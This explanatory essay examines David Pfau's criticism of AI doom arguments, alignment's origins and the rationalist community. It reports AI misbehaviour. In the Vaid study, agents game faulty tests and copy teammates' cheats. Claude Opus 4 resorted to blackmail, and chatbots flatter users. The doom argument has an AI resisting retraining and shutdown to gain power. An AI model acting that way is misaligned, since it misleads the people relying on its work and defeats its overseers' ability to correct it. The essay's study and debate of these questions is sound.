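# David Pfau's criticism of AI doom arguments and of the rationalist community

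## Who David Pfau is and what the dispute is about

David Pfau is a staff research scientist at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, where he applies neural networks to physics. He and his colleagues built FermiNet, a network that calculates how the electrons in a molecule behave, and he worked on software that controls the plasma inside an experimental fusion reactor. In posts on X and Bluesky, he has also criticised the argument that AI may destroy humanity and the communities that developed that argument.

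For years that argument circulated within a fairly small group. It reached a much wider public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a long and hostile history of the people behind the argument, opens with Coxon's farewell note, in which he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Six days later, a former employee of Google DeepMind, where Pfau works, warned that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent it might be running out (Reuters, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’*, 2026). Pfau works in the same industry but disagrees with the argument.

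### From neuroscience to DeepMind

Pfau came to AI from neuroscience. He was a research assistant at the University of California, Berkeley, in Mike DeWeese's group, which was part of both the physics department and the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. He took his PhD at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. According to his home page, he worked there with Liam Paninski on algorithms for analyzing brain recordings, and with Frank Wood on Bayesian statistics for language models and other sequential data. These language models were of an older kind, from well before chatbots made the term familiar. The show notes for *David Pfau*, an interview on The Gradient Podcast, list a 2010 paper of his and date his dissertation, *Learning Structure in Time Series for Neuroscience and Beyond*, to 2015.

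He joined DeepMind after Columbia, though his home page doesn't give the year. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *David Pfau*, lists him at the company in London. *David Pfau*, an undated biography from the San Francisco arts organisation Gray Area, describes him as studying unsupervised learning (finding structure in unlabelled data) and creative uses of neural networks that trick human vision. By 2020 he was publishing on quantum physics. He is now also a visiting professor in the physics department of Imperial College London, supervising research that applies deep learning to quantum mechanics.

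The newest paper on his home page is from November 2025, so the job description there is reasonably current. He lists his research interests as computational physics, the control of fusion plasmas, and the connections between geometry and unsupervised learning, and does not mention AI safety among them.

### The vocabulary

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

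People tend to forget the second half of that definition. Benthall (2026) takes the title *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase by the researcher Samuel Marks and asks, with some exasperation, what could be as bad as extinction. The usual answer is a permanent loss of control, in which people go on living but machines, or whoever commands them, make every important decision.

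Benthall has another complaint, and it is harder to answer. One systematic way to think about risk is as a product:

R = H × E × V

Here H is the probability of the hazard, E (the exposure) is the value of what could be lost, and V is how vulnerable that thing is to the hazard. In the case of AI and extinction, E is enormous because it includes every human life between now and the death of the sun. The hazard is specified only as "AI", a term broad enough to cover both FermiNet and chatbots. Nobody has measured H or V, and with E so large, almost any guess at them yields an alarming R.

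In 1945 physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire and found a comfortable margin of safety. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, begins with this episode and points out that the physicists could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. There is no comparable theory of how a very capable AI would behave. People worried about AI can use that fact to argue that nobody should build such an AI before doing the calculation, and sceptics can use it to argue that a probability of doom without a theory behind it is only a feeling expressed as a number.

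Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person in almost every field. FermiNet is neither, because it does calculations that no physicist could do by hand but can do nothing else. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, which is difficult partly because people struggle to write down exactly what they intend.

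The AI doom argument combines these to conclude that AI more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. It rests on premises about what goals such a system would have and how it would pursue them. Because the conclusion is that extinction is probable, someone who puts the chance at two per cent may reject the argument as it stands and still think AI is the most urgent problem in the world.

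According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, people who feared extinction from AI were the first to call themselves AI safety advocates, but they gave up the name after groups with smaller worries adopted it. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, treats AI safety and AI doom as separate subjects. The distinction matters when reading critics of AI doom, because a person can reject the prediction of extinction and still want AI systems to be safe.

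### The rationalists and the effective altruists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, did more than anyone else to spread the argument. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first aimed to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, but within a few years he came to think that such an AI would be lethal unless someone solved alignment first. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a group blog about how to think more accurately, including how far to change one's mind on new evidence and how to catch one's own biases. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten. Readers who came for essays on probability found the argument about AI on the same site, often by the same author.

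A popular theory holds that the warnings are a sales pitch. Goedecke writes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many people read Coxon's note this way, as publicity for regulation or a way to lift share prices. Goedecke replies that AI researchers have been writing about extinction since the mid-2000s, with Yudkowsky as the founding figure. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist then, so the idea cannot have begun as their advertising, though a company could still use an old and sincere idea commercially.

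The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument an academic form, and in his 2016 Idle Words talk Cegłowski named Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among those it had persuaded. One former believer writes in *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that they read Bostrom's book when it came out, adopted the rationalist picture "almost by default", and held it for about a decade until the physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity changed their mind. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. In a LessWrong post of the same title for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and recall that Congressman Brad Sherman held the book up in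 the chambers of Congress.

Effective altruism, or EA, is a separate movement with many of the same members. It uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good. It developed around 2009 among philosophers at Oxford, the best known of whom are William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and its early causes were mostly poverty and disease in poor countries. Existential risk drew interest within EA because the movement already compared causes by the number of lives at stake. By that reasoning, if a vast number of people might one day exist, slightly reducing the chance of extinction does more good than almost anything else. EA donors became large funders of AI safety work.

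Torres (2026), once a defender of effective altruism (EA) and now extremely hostile to it, calls the movement a dangerous cult in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* and holds it responsible for Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had lunch with MacAskill in 2012, gave heavily to EA causes and later went to prison for fraud. Despite Torres's hostility, the lunch and the fraud are matters of record. They are reasons to be careful about trusting the movement's judgement of people and money, but they do not change the probability of an AI catastrophe.

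### A critic on the inside

The people who feared AI and the people who built it overlapped from the start. Benthall notes that worry about existential risk helped motivate many founders of AI laboratories. According to Salon (2024), Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a prominent voice on extinction risk, put in $25 million and led a $124 million funding round when Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Salon's writer thought it absurd to fund a race that one expects to kill everyone. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for cautious people to be among those building it.

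In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball regards the extinction story as something the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Coxon, who takes the danger seriously, also spoke as if the people building AI all agreed. Pfau, a sceptic who works in the industry, is a counterexample to these generalisations, but his case doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree with him.

Pfau also knows the technology, which believers in AI doom often say sceptics do not. He has worked in machine learning since at least 2010, and in 2025 he and colleagues published a new algorithm for reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding what it does well. Reinforcement learning is central to many fears about AI that pursues the wrong goal. Pfau is less of an authority on other parts of the question, such as whether large language models deceive their users or resist correction,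 because his published work is mostly on physics and the mathematics of learning and does not test this. His employer would also suffer if governments decided its main product was too dangerous to build. That is not evidence of bad faith, and employees who say that AI is dangerous, and therefore immensely powerful, could be suspected of self-interest too. But it is a reason to judge his arguments on their merits rather than by his job title.

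### Where he has said it

Pfau's arguments are scattered, mostly across posts of a sentence or two. Pinker and Alexander, by contrast, have been arguing about the same subject at essay length. Pinker turned down a live debate and set out his reasons for doubt in a letter. In October 2026, Alexander accused him of writing dishonourably about AI risk in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Readers can follow that dispute step by step and see which of one man's premises the other objects to.

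Pfau's Bluesky profile includes the line "Views my own, unfortunately", a joking disclaimer that he does not speak for Google DeepMind. His posts from the spring of 2025 mix paper announcements with jokes and comments on the news. One reads, in full, "Goodhart's law rules everything around me." Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Alignment researchers cite it often, because their standard example of failure is an AI that maximises a flawed score. The post might refer to their concerns, but it is also a pun on a rap lyric, and he might have been thinking of university rankings. In another post, Pfau points out that the whole plot of *2001: A Space Odyssey* depends on an AI driven mad by contradictory instructions. Without knowing what prompted that post, readers can't tell whether he meant it as a serious warning or a joke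 about a chatbot in the news that week.

Other posts make sense only alongside what he was responding to. In May 2025, he commented on a new paper with a remark about where the idea of AI alignment came from, and a reader who sees only the remark will miss that he was praising somebody. Reposts are even weaker evidence of his views. He reposted another user's comparison between stories of "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" and the early days of radio, when some listeners believed they could tune in to heaven. He clearly found the comparison worth sharing, but we can't tell how far he agreed with it.

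Authors can also delete their posts, and X shows little to anyone without an account. Mirror sites keep copies of Bluesky feeds, but a copy may mix posts, replies and reposts without dates or threads, so the reader has to work out the order from the events they mention. Pfau was also writing for two different audiences. He complained on Bluesky that his latest paper had drawn far less interest there than on "the other site", and that Bluesky had become an echo chamber. A jibe that one audience would take as banter might seem to the other like a considered position.

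The longest record of Pfau thinking aloud is *David Pfau* (2024), a two-hour interview with Daniel Bashir for The Gradient Podcast, released on 11 July 2024. The outline in the show notes lists a segment near the start on Pfau "the 'critic'", which lasts little more than a minute, and none of the headings mentions extinction or AI risk. Nearly all the rest is about his research. About eleven minutes, from 1:21 to 1:32, cover what current deep learning lacks and the uses of large language models, so the interview is a better guide to his doubts about the technology than to his quarrel with the rationalists. The models he was discussing were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

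## His objection to AI alignment and to the community behind it

In May 2025 Pfau wrote on Bluesky that AI alignment came from a community whose members believed they could "solve morals like it was a CS problem set", meaning computer science homework, where each question has a known right answer that a clever student can find alone. He didn't name the community, but he evidently meant the rationalists. He then welcomed "a more nuanced take", a new paper by colleagues at Google DeepMind.

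Pfau claims that the people who started work on alignment believed ethics had a computable answer, and he implies that it does not. Alignment could still be a sound field even if its founders were naive about morals, just as chemistry owes a good deal to alchemists who were wrong about gold. The paper he praised is about how to make AI safe, so he was not dismissing AI safety.

It is the only post about the rationalists in his Bluesky feed from April and May 2025. None of Pfau's own posts from those weeks mentions effective altruism or longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now. One sentence is weak evidence that he holds a broader theory, so what follows examines the claim in that sentence.

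### The quilt paper

Joel Leibo, Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets, William Cunningham, Sébastien Krier, Manfred Diaz and Simon Osindero wrote *Societal and technological progress* (2025). Diaz is at the Mila institute in Quebec and the others work at Google DeepMind, but they note that the opinions are their own. Pfau had no part in the paper. They take their main image from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. Rorty contrasted this with the view that progress means seeing some deep truth more clearly.

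They argue against what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents would end up with the same beliefs and values if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability, and were free from bias and coercion. They find this assumption in much thinking about alignment, especially among rationalists. They call it an axiom because they think one can drop it and keep the rest of AI safety, much as geometers dropped Euclid's parallel postulate and got consistent geometries of curved surfaces.

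Leibo and colleagues base part of their case on the observation that people go on disagreeing even after more education, information and time to think. Asked how to divide something fairly, some people will answer equally and others by need, effort or rank, and each answer implies a different economy. The paper also draws on research into cultural evolution. People inherit rules without knowing which ones hold a society together and which are merely silly, because neighbours punish a breach of either kind in the same way. Conversation alone is therefore unlikely to separate the important rules from the rest. Leibo and colleagues also treat standards of evidence as local norms, so that even questions of fact carry no guarantee of agreement. Many readers will not want to go that far, and the argument about morals doesn't require it.

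Leibo and colleagues accuse the alignment community of "mistake theory", a term they borrow from the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. A "mistake theorist" thinks people disagree because somebody has made an error, while a "conflict theorist" thinks their interests or values clash. Alexander is one of the community's best-known writers, so the community had at least noticed the alternative.

Instead of agreement, they would rely on whatever already keeps people who disagree from fighting, such as courts, legislatures, property rules and habits of compromise. A litigant obeys a ruling she hates because she accepts the court. For AI they propose four design principles:

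- **Contextual grounding:** a system gets enough information about its setting to know what is appropriate there.
- **Community customization:** the people who use a system can shape its norms, within limits that the wider society sets.
- **Continual adaptation:** the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release.
- **Polycentric governance:** users, developers, platforms and regulators all have some authority over it, and nobody has all of it.

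Different tools could still share a single base model. Its maker would keep the basic safety guardrails and other developers would adapt the rest, so a comedy-writing tool could make a joke that would be out of place in tech support.

The obvious worry is relativism, since an AI fitted to local norms might help some communities carry out practices that outsiders regard as atrocities. Leibo and colleagues reply that researchers can rigorously study how people coexist even where norms differ, and that people can defend a ban on war crimes for practical reasons without calling it a timeless truth. This is a respectable account of where limits come from, but a developer can't use it to decide where to put them, and the phrase "broader societal constraints" covers most of the hard cases without resolving them.

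They also consider an AI powerful enough to manipulate or ignore the people correcting it. They want feedback from many independent sources, and institutions that stop any one person, company or machine from gathering overwhelming power. These are sensible goals, but they leave open how anyone would build the safeguards.

### What Yudkowsky actually proposed

Their chief example of the convergence assumption is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which is also the best test of Pfau's historical account. The essay begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request but disappoint him, so Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision (box A) from his volition (the box with the diamond).

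He then applies the distinction to humanity as a whole. A superintelligence would study human minds and estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where these extrapolated wishes strongly agreed. Three quantities limit how far anyone should trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable a wish is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now.

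All this does sound like a computer scientist's homework, and Pfau's phrase describes its style very well. The procedure takes in brain states and outputs a reading of humanity's will. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a muddled one held by 60 per cent, and somebody has to choose the weights. Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

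This objection overlooks what Yudkowsky believed about morals. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying theory of ethics to find. He ridiculed programmers who wanted to give an AI Ten Commandments or Four Great Moral Principles, because people have hundreds of drives and any such list would leave most of them out. His proposal to extrapolate human wishes was supposed to fail visibly and safely if those wishes turned out to be too chaotic. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton 2010), a later paper on the proposal, presents it as an alternative to programming in any particular moral theory.

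Yudkowsky also worried about people whose values were violently opposed to his. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers writing a superintelligence and asked what advice he would want them to follow. Telling them to abandon Islam would be as useless as their telling him to implement the Qur'an. He thought the only advice both sides could give each other was to distrust their present selves and include everyone in the extrapolation. He didn't know whether careful projects with different values would still have something to fight over.

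He also considered choosing good values a problem of middling difficulty, easier than building a goal system that didn't kill everyone by accident. His example of such an accident was an AI that learns to make people smile and then covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Within days he decided that parts of the essay were out of date. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* entry lists the possibility that human values may not converge as one of the proposal's main problems, so the community had already written down this objection itself.

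Yudkowsky is even further from Pfau's description in *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), where he argues that human value has many parts and that losing just one could ruin the future. A mind with almost every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay a single perfect experience forever. It wouldn't notice the omission, because evolution happened to give people boredom and most possible minds would lack it. Competent students all reach the same answer to a problem set, but Yudkowsky argues that extremely competent minds need not share any values. He does write about "human morals" as if they were a single inheritance, though, and he says little in that essay about humans who disagree with one another.

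*Societal and technological progress* was posted on LessWrong itself, where disagreement was likely. One reader commented that its description of rationalists was strange, since values are free parameters in rational behaviour, different people have different ones, and few rationalists would see any need to agree on them. Yudkowsky's essays largely support the reader's view.

A narrower complaint still holds against extrapolated volition, because it puts what people would want after ideal reflection ahead of what they want now. A dissenter may reasonably resent being told that a wiser version of herself agrees with the majority. Yudkowsky saw this danger among humans. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. But he thought different precautions applied to a superintelligence, and that exception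 gives Pfau and the quilt authors the most to object to.

### Christiano's narrower definition

Pfau is right about where the term came from. Yudkowsky's institute worked with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to introduce "AI alignment" in place of "Friendly AI", a term that made the job sound like choosing nice values. But the meaning then shifted. The researcher Paul Christiano had at first used "the alignment problem" to mean building AI that shares human values. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines alignment more narrowly, calling an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants.

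Christiano has in mind something like a human assistant. Suppose the assistant buys her employer apples because she thinks he likes them, when he really prefers oranges. She was trying to do what he wanted, so by Christiano's definition she is aligned. More knowledge would make her a better assistant without making her more aligned. An AI could meet this standard without anyone having solved ethics, because whether it is trying to help is a separate question from what is right. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave the stereotypical failure as an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Recognizing that as a failure does not require choosing between Kant's ethics and Mill's.

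This is the best answer to Pfau's remark, but it means accepting that an AI that faithfully helps a murderer is aligned with the murderer. Christiano also concedes that "what H wants", where H is the operator, is an even more troublesome idea than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the problem. Working out what one operator wants is mostly a matter of understanding that person, but when H is a family, a company or a country, somebody has to decide whose wishes count, which is again a moral question.

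In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad also divide alignment into a normative problem (which values to give a system) and a technical one (how to make it act on them). They find a rapidly growing research programme on the technical problem and relatively little work on the normative one. If they are right, most alignment researchers have not been trying to solve morals. Dale and Saad add that technical proposals often simply assume AI should follow human preferences, and Pfau could fairly ask whose preferences it should follow.

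### A question about the end of life

Suppose a woman with a terminal illness asks an AI assistant how assisted dying works where she lives. Her son, who believes that ending a life is always wrong, asks the same assistant how to change her mind.

The mother and son may disagree partly about facts. *Convergence and compromise*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Better evidence could settle that kind of disagreement, but the mother and son may agree on every statistic and still disagree about whether she has the right to end her life. The essay is sceptical that agreement brought about by evidence gives good grounds for expecting people's morals to converge. This counts against the view that effective altruists take convergence for granted.

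Christiano's definition works well while each of them is a separate operator. The assistant explains the law accurately to her and helps him say what he means. The definition works badly if the two ask for one care plan, or if the hospital that runs the assistant has its own policy. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, the assistant would look for what both would want on reflection and hold back where it found no coherence. He wanted the scheme to require less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. But holding back isn't neutral here, because the woman goes on living in a condition she wants to leave.

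Under the quilt model, the law would set the outer limits and institutions would differ within them. A Catholic hospice might run an assistant that declines to discuss the subject, while a clinic across town might run one that explains it. Doctors and hospitals in many countries already differ in this way. A patient in the Catholic hospice who wants to discuss the subject would still be badly off, so a legislature might require the hospice's assistant to tell her where else to ask. Pfau's implied claim about morality is strongest in cases like this, because such a rule is a bargain between people who still disagree, and no amount of computing would have shown it to be correct.

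### Agents that cheat

One of Pfau's jokes is about Goodhart's law. Reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, is a case of that law. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it in AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with little human direction.

Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong visible test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing special code for particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task as specified was supposed to write ABORT and explain why. An honest agent could therefore report the fault or submit correct code and fail, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

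Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The main results for gpt-5.6-luna were these:

| What the agent had to go on | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, plus a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
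| A record with only honest work in it | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had, in nearly every case, rejected | 34% |

That one statement about acceptance caused much of the cheating. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

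Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Forty-four per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The habit didn't always last, as all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on the next problem. Behaviour also differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming tasks, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often agents cheat at work.

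They are still enough to show that alignment includes a problem Pfau's remark doesn't address. The rule was explicit, and no moral tradition conflicted with it. A complete and universally accepted theory of ethics would not have fixed the faulty test or made the agents report it.

The study also poses a difficulty for the quilt paper, in which Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to learn what is appropriate from the groups around them. Vaid's agents seem to have done that, and learned that the group tolerated cheating. Yet the remedies Vaid suggests are the kind Leibo's group favours: hidden tests before the system accepts any work, early warnings from honest agents, and a way to reverse a bad acceptance. Timing made a great difference. After an honest agent's warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted.

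Leibo and Vezhnevets have since encountered the problem in their own work, as co-authors of a study of cheating in a swarm of research agents. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

### HAL's orders

Pfau's post about the contradictory instructions in *2001: A Space Odyssey* concerns this second kind of failure. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL, the ship's computer, is supposed to give the crew accurate information but also has orders to hide the purpose of their mission, and it ends up killing most of them.

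What Pfau describes may be an alignment failure, though he doesn't use the word. HAL's makers wanted two incompatible things, which is a clear case of Christiano's difficulty with "what H wants". But Pfau was talking about a film, so his post is hardly a prediction about real systems or a concession to people who expect AI to kill everyone. It is also consistent with his problem-set remark, because HAL's makers could have avoided the disaster without a theory of ethics, by checking whether a machine could obey both orders.

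Yudkowsky's 2004 rule for this situation was that an AI that finds too much contradiction in what people want should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess. HAL had no such instruction, but Vaid's agents had one in the line about writing ABORT, and many of them still cheated.

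## The extinction argument, and where Pfau stands among AI researchers

Pfau's remark about homework leaves the doom argument itself untouched. The best-known statement of that argument is Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It comes down to four premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence, and may do so fairly soon.
2. Its goals would probably differ from ours.
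3. It would seek power and resist correction.
4. People could not stop it.

### How the argument works

In *The Problem*, a free introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) begin by arguing that AI progress has no ceiling at human level. One of their examples is the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Bensinger and colleagues would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most human work, but AI has since improved outside games too. Yudkowsky and colleagues point to coding agents that automate hours of a programmer's work and to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with the hacking ability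 of a nation state. The book's title is a conditional, so the argument would be less urgent but equally sound if superintelligence took fifty years.

Developers train a modern AI by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the numbers inside a neural network, each of which improves its score a little. They do not write its goals by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced peacocks with enormous tails and people who love ice cream, both of which would have been hard to predict. They expect a mature AI's preferences to be just as unpredictable and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes this passage in order to attack it.

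The next step in the argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more computers and electricity, and harder to reach if the system is switched off. An AI that cared only about proving theorems would therefore have reason to take over data centres and to prevent anyone from retraining it to care about something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to die as a side effect of such efforts, without any malice on the AI's part.

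They think nobody could intervene because of what they call the gap between "before and after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their safety methods only on the weak system, but the methods have to work on the strong one at the first attempt.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so its probability is a product:

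P(doom) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Someone who gives each factor 80 per cent gets a total of about 41 per cent, and someone who gives each 95 per cent gets about 81 per cent. A sceptic therefore needs to find only one unlikely step, while Yudkowsky and Soares need to be nearly certain of every step. But this calculation covers a single superintelligence. If five companies each built one, and each system had an independent 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the total risk would again be about 41 per cent. Laboratories copy one another's methods, so the chances would not be independent and the total would be lower.

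### Pfau's own position

In his available posts, papers and interviews, Pfau states no view on any of the four premises, has no exchange with Yudkowsky, Soares or another well-known proponent, and takes no position on the main attempts to turn the argument into policy.

Those attempts had very different aims. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called on laboratories in an open letter to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Two months later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models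 down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By July 2026 some people inside the laboratories were discussing a worldwide slowdown. The podcast host Liron Shapira quotes an OpenAI employee who would "likely press that magic button" if coordination were possible.

A missing signature would be weak evidence of what Pfau thinks about these issues. Leading researchers in AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased decisions and surveillance, did not sign either the 2023 letter or the 2023 statement. Some critics of the letter were themselves working to reduce the dangers of AI and thought it gave too much attention to speculative ones.

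One line in Pfau's Bluesky feed seems more promising. It compares some way of setting national policy to using a Ouija board, but it appears without context and may not be his. His doubts about generative AI might be a reason to expect superintelligence later, but he would have to draw that conclusion himself. Other researchers have made the sceptical case at length, and they do not all reject the same premises.

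### The Noema essay

Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded to the 2023 extinction statement with *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an article in the magazine Noema. Richards works on computer science and neuroscience at McGill University, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which owns Pfau's employer. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible. They also accept that it could cause human extinction, but they think this very unlikely and expect plenty of warning.

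They note that a species usually drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and argue that AI is not in a position to do any of these things to us. People supply its electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and preserve humanity, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only if machines ran the entire economy, from mining to chip-making, and people could intervene at each major step towards such an economy, which would be a "checkpoint". Weapons of mass destruction are another checkpoint, because an AI could not use them on its own unless governments had first given it control of them.

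Richards and colleagues also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. During the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This refutes a crude argument about intelligence, but it is an awkward example for them. The plants destroyed other species as a by-product of their own growth, which is roughly how Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to die.

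The argument from dependence has a similar weakness, since an AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive only for as long as it needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with a story about someone who tries to enslave young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, once they are mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you." An AI that understood its dependence might behave well at every checkpoint, and people might then let it proceed. Richards and colleagues do consider an AI that manipulates people into building what it needs. Their remedy is public education and software of the kind used against phishing, which is a modest defence against an AI cleverer than any of its designers.

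Their argument is stronger when they ask what deserves attention now. They compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, which is an extreme case of the problem Benthall found with enormous stakes. The usual reply is that the probability is not tiny. Bensinger and colleagues cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has called a 10 per cent chance within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments and has also put the risk above 50 per cent. Figures that far apart are not measurements, but a person who sincerely believes either of them is not making Pascal's mistake.

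Richards and colleagues then ask why anyone who finds the danger plausible doesn't want to stop all AI research. They suspect that most researchers would oppose a ban, and infer that those researchers privately think extinction is very unlikely. That may be true of some signatories of the 2023 statement, but the argument doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

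Their last argument is that governments and researchers have limited attention, so alarm about extinction diverts it from surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs. Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, make a related case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, though they say they take long-term risks seriously too. Whether one worry displaces another is a question of fact, and Richards and colleagues answer it with hypothetical cases. Rules against releasing models openly, for instance, might reduce the danger of a rogue AI but make monopolies harder to prevent. The two aims do conflict there, but other measures serve both. Richards and colleagues expect everyone to agree on keeping autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command.

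### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, open by noting that critics say their work endangers the world. They have an obvious interest in the outcome, but they engage with the book much more closely than most reviewers. Their main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. A theory about how training shapes motives ought to predict something about today's systems, because if it only makes predictions about a future superintelligence, nobody can test it until it is too late.

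Yudkowsky and Soares do list some evidence in an online appendix. It includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. They regard these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, and that Hitler was a person.

This is a good answer to the word "alien" but a weaker one to the argument itself. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed out that a single human with superhuman powers would also be terrifying, simply because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. Another commenter correctly objected that this changes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but the amended version keeps all four premises and is harder to refute.

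Barnett and colleagues are particularly scornful of the suggestion that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives. They compare it to suspecting, without specific evidence, that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. The comparison leaves out the reason for the suspicion. Companies repeatedly train chatbots until they sound friendly, so a chatbot would sound friendly whatever its motives. A salesman's warmth is weak evidence for the same reason, although most salesmen mean no harm.

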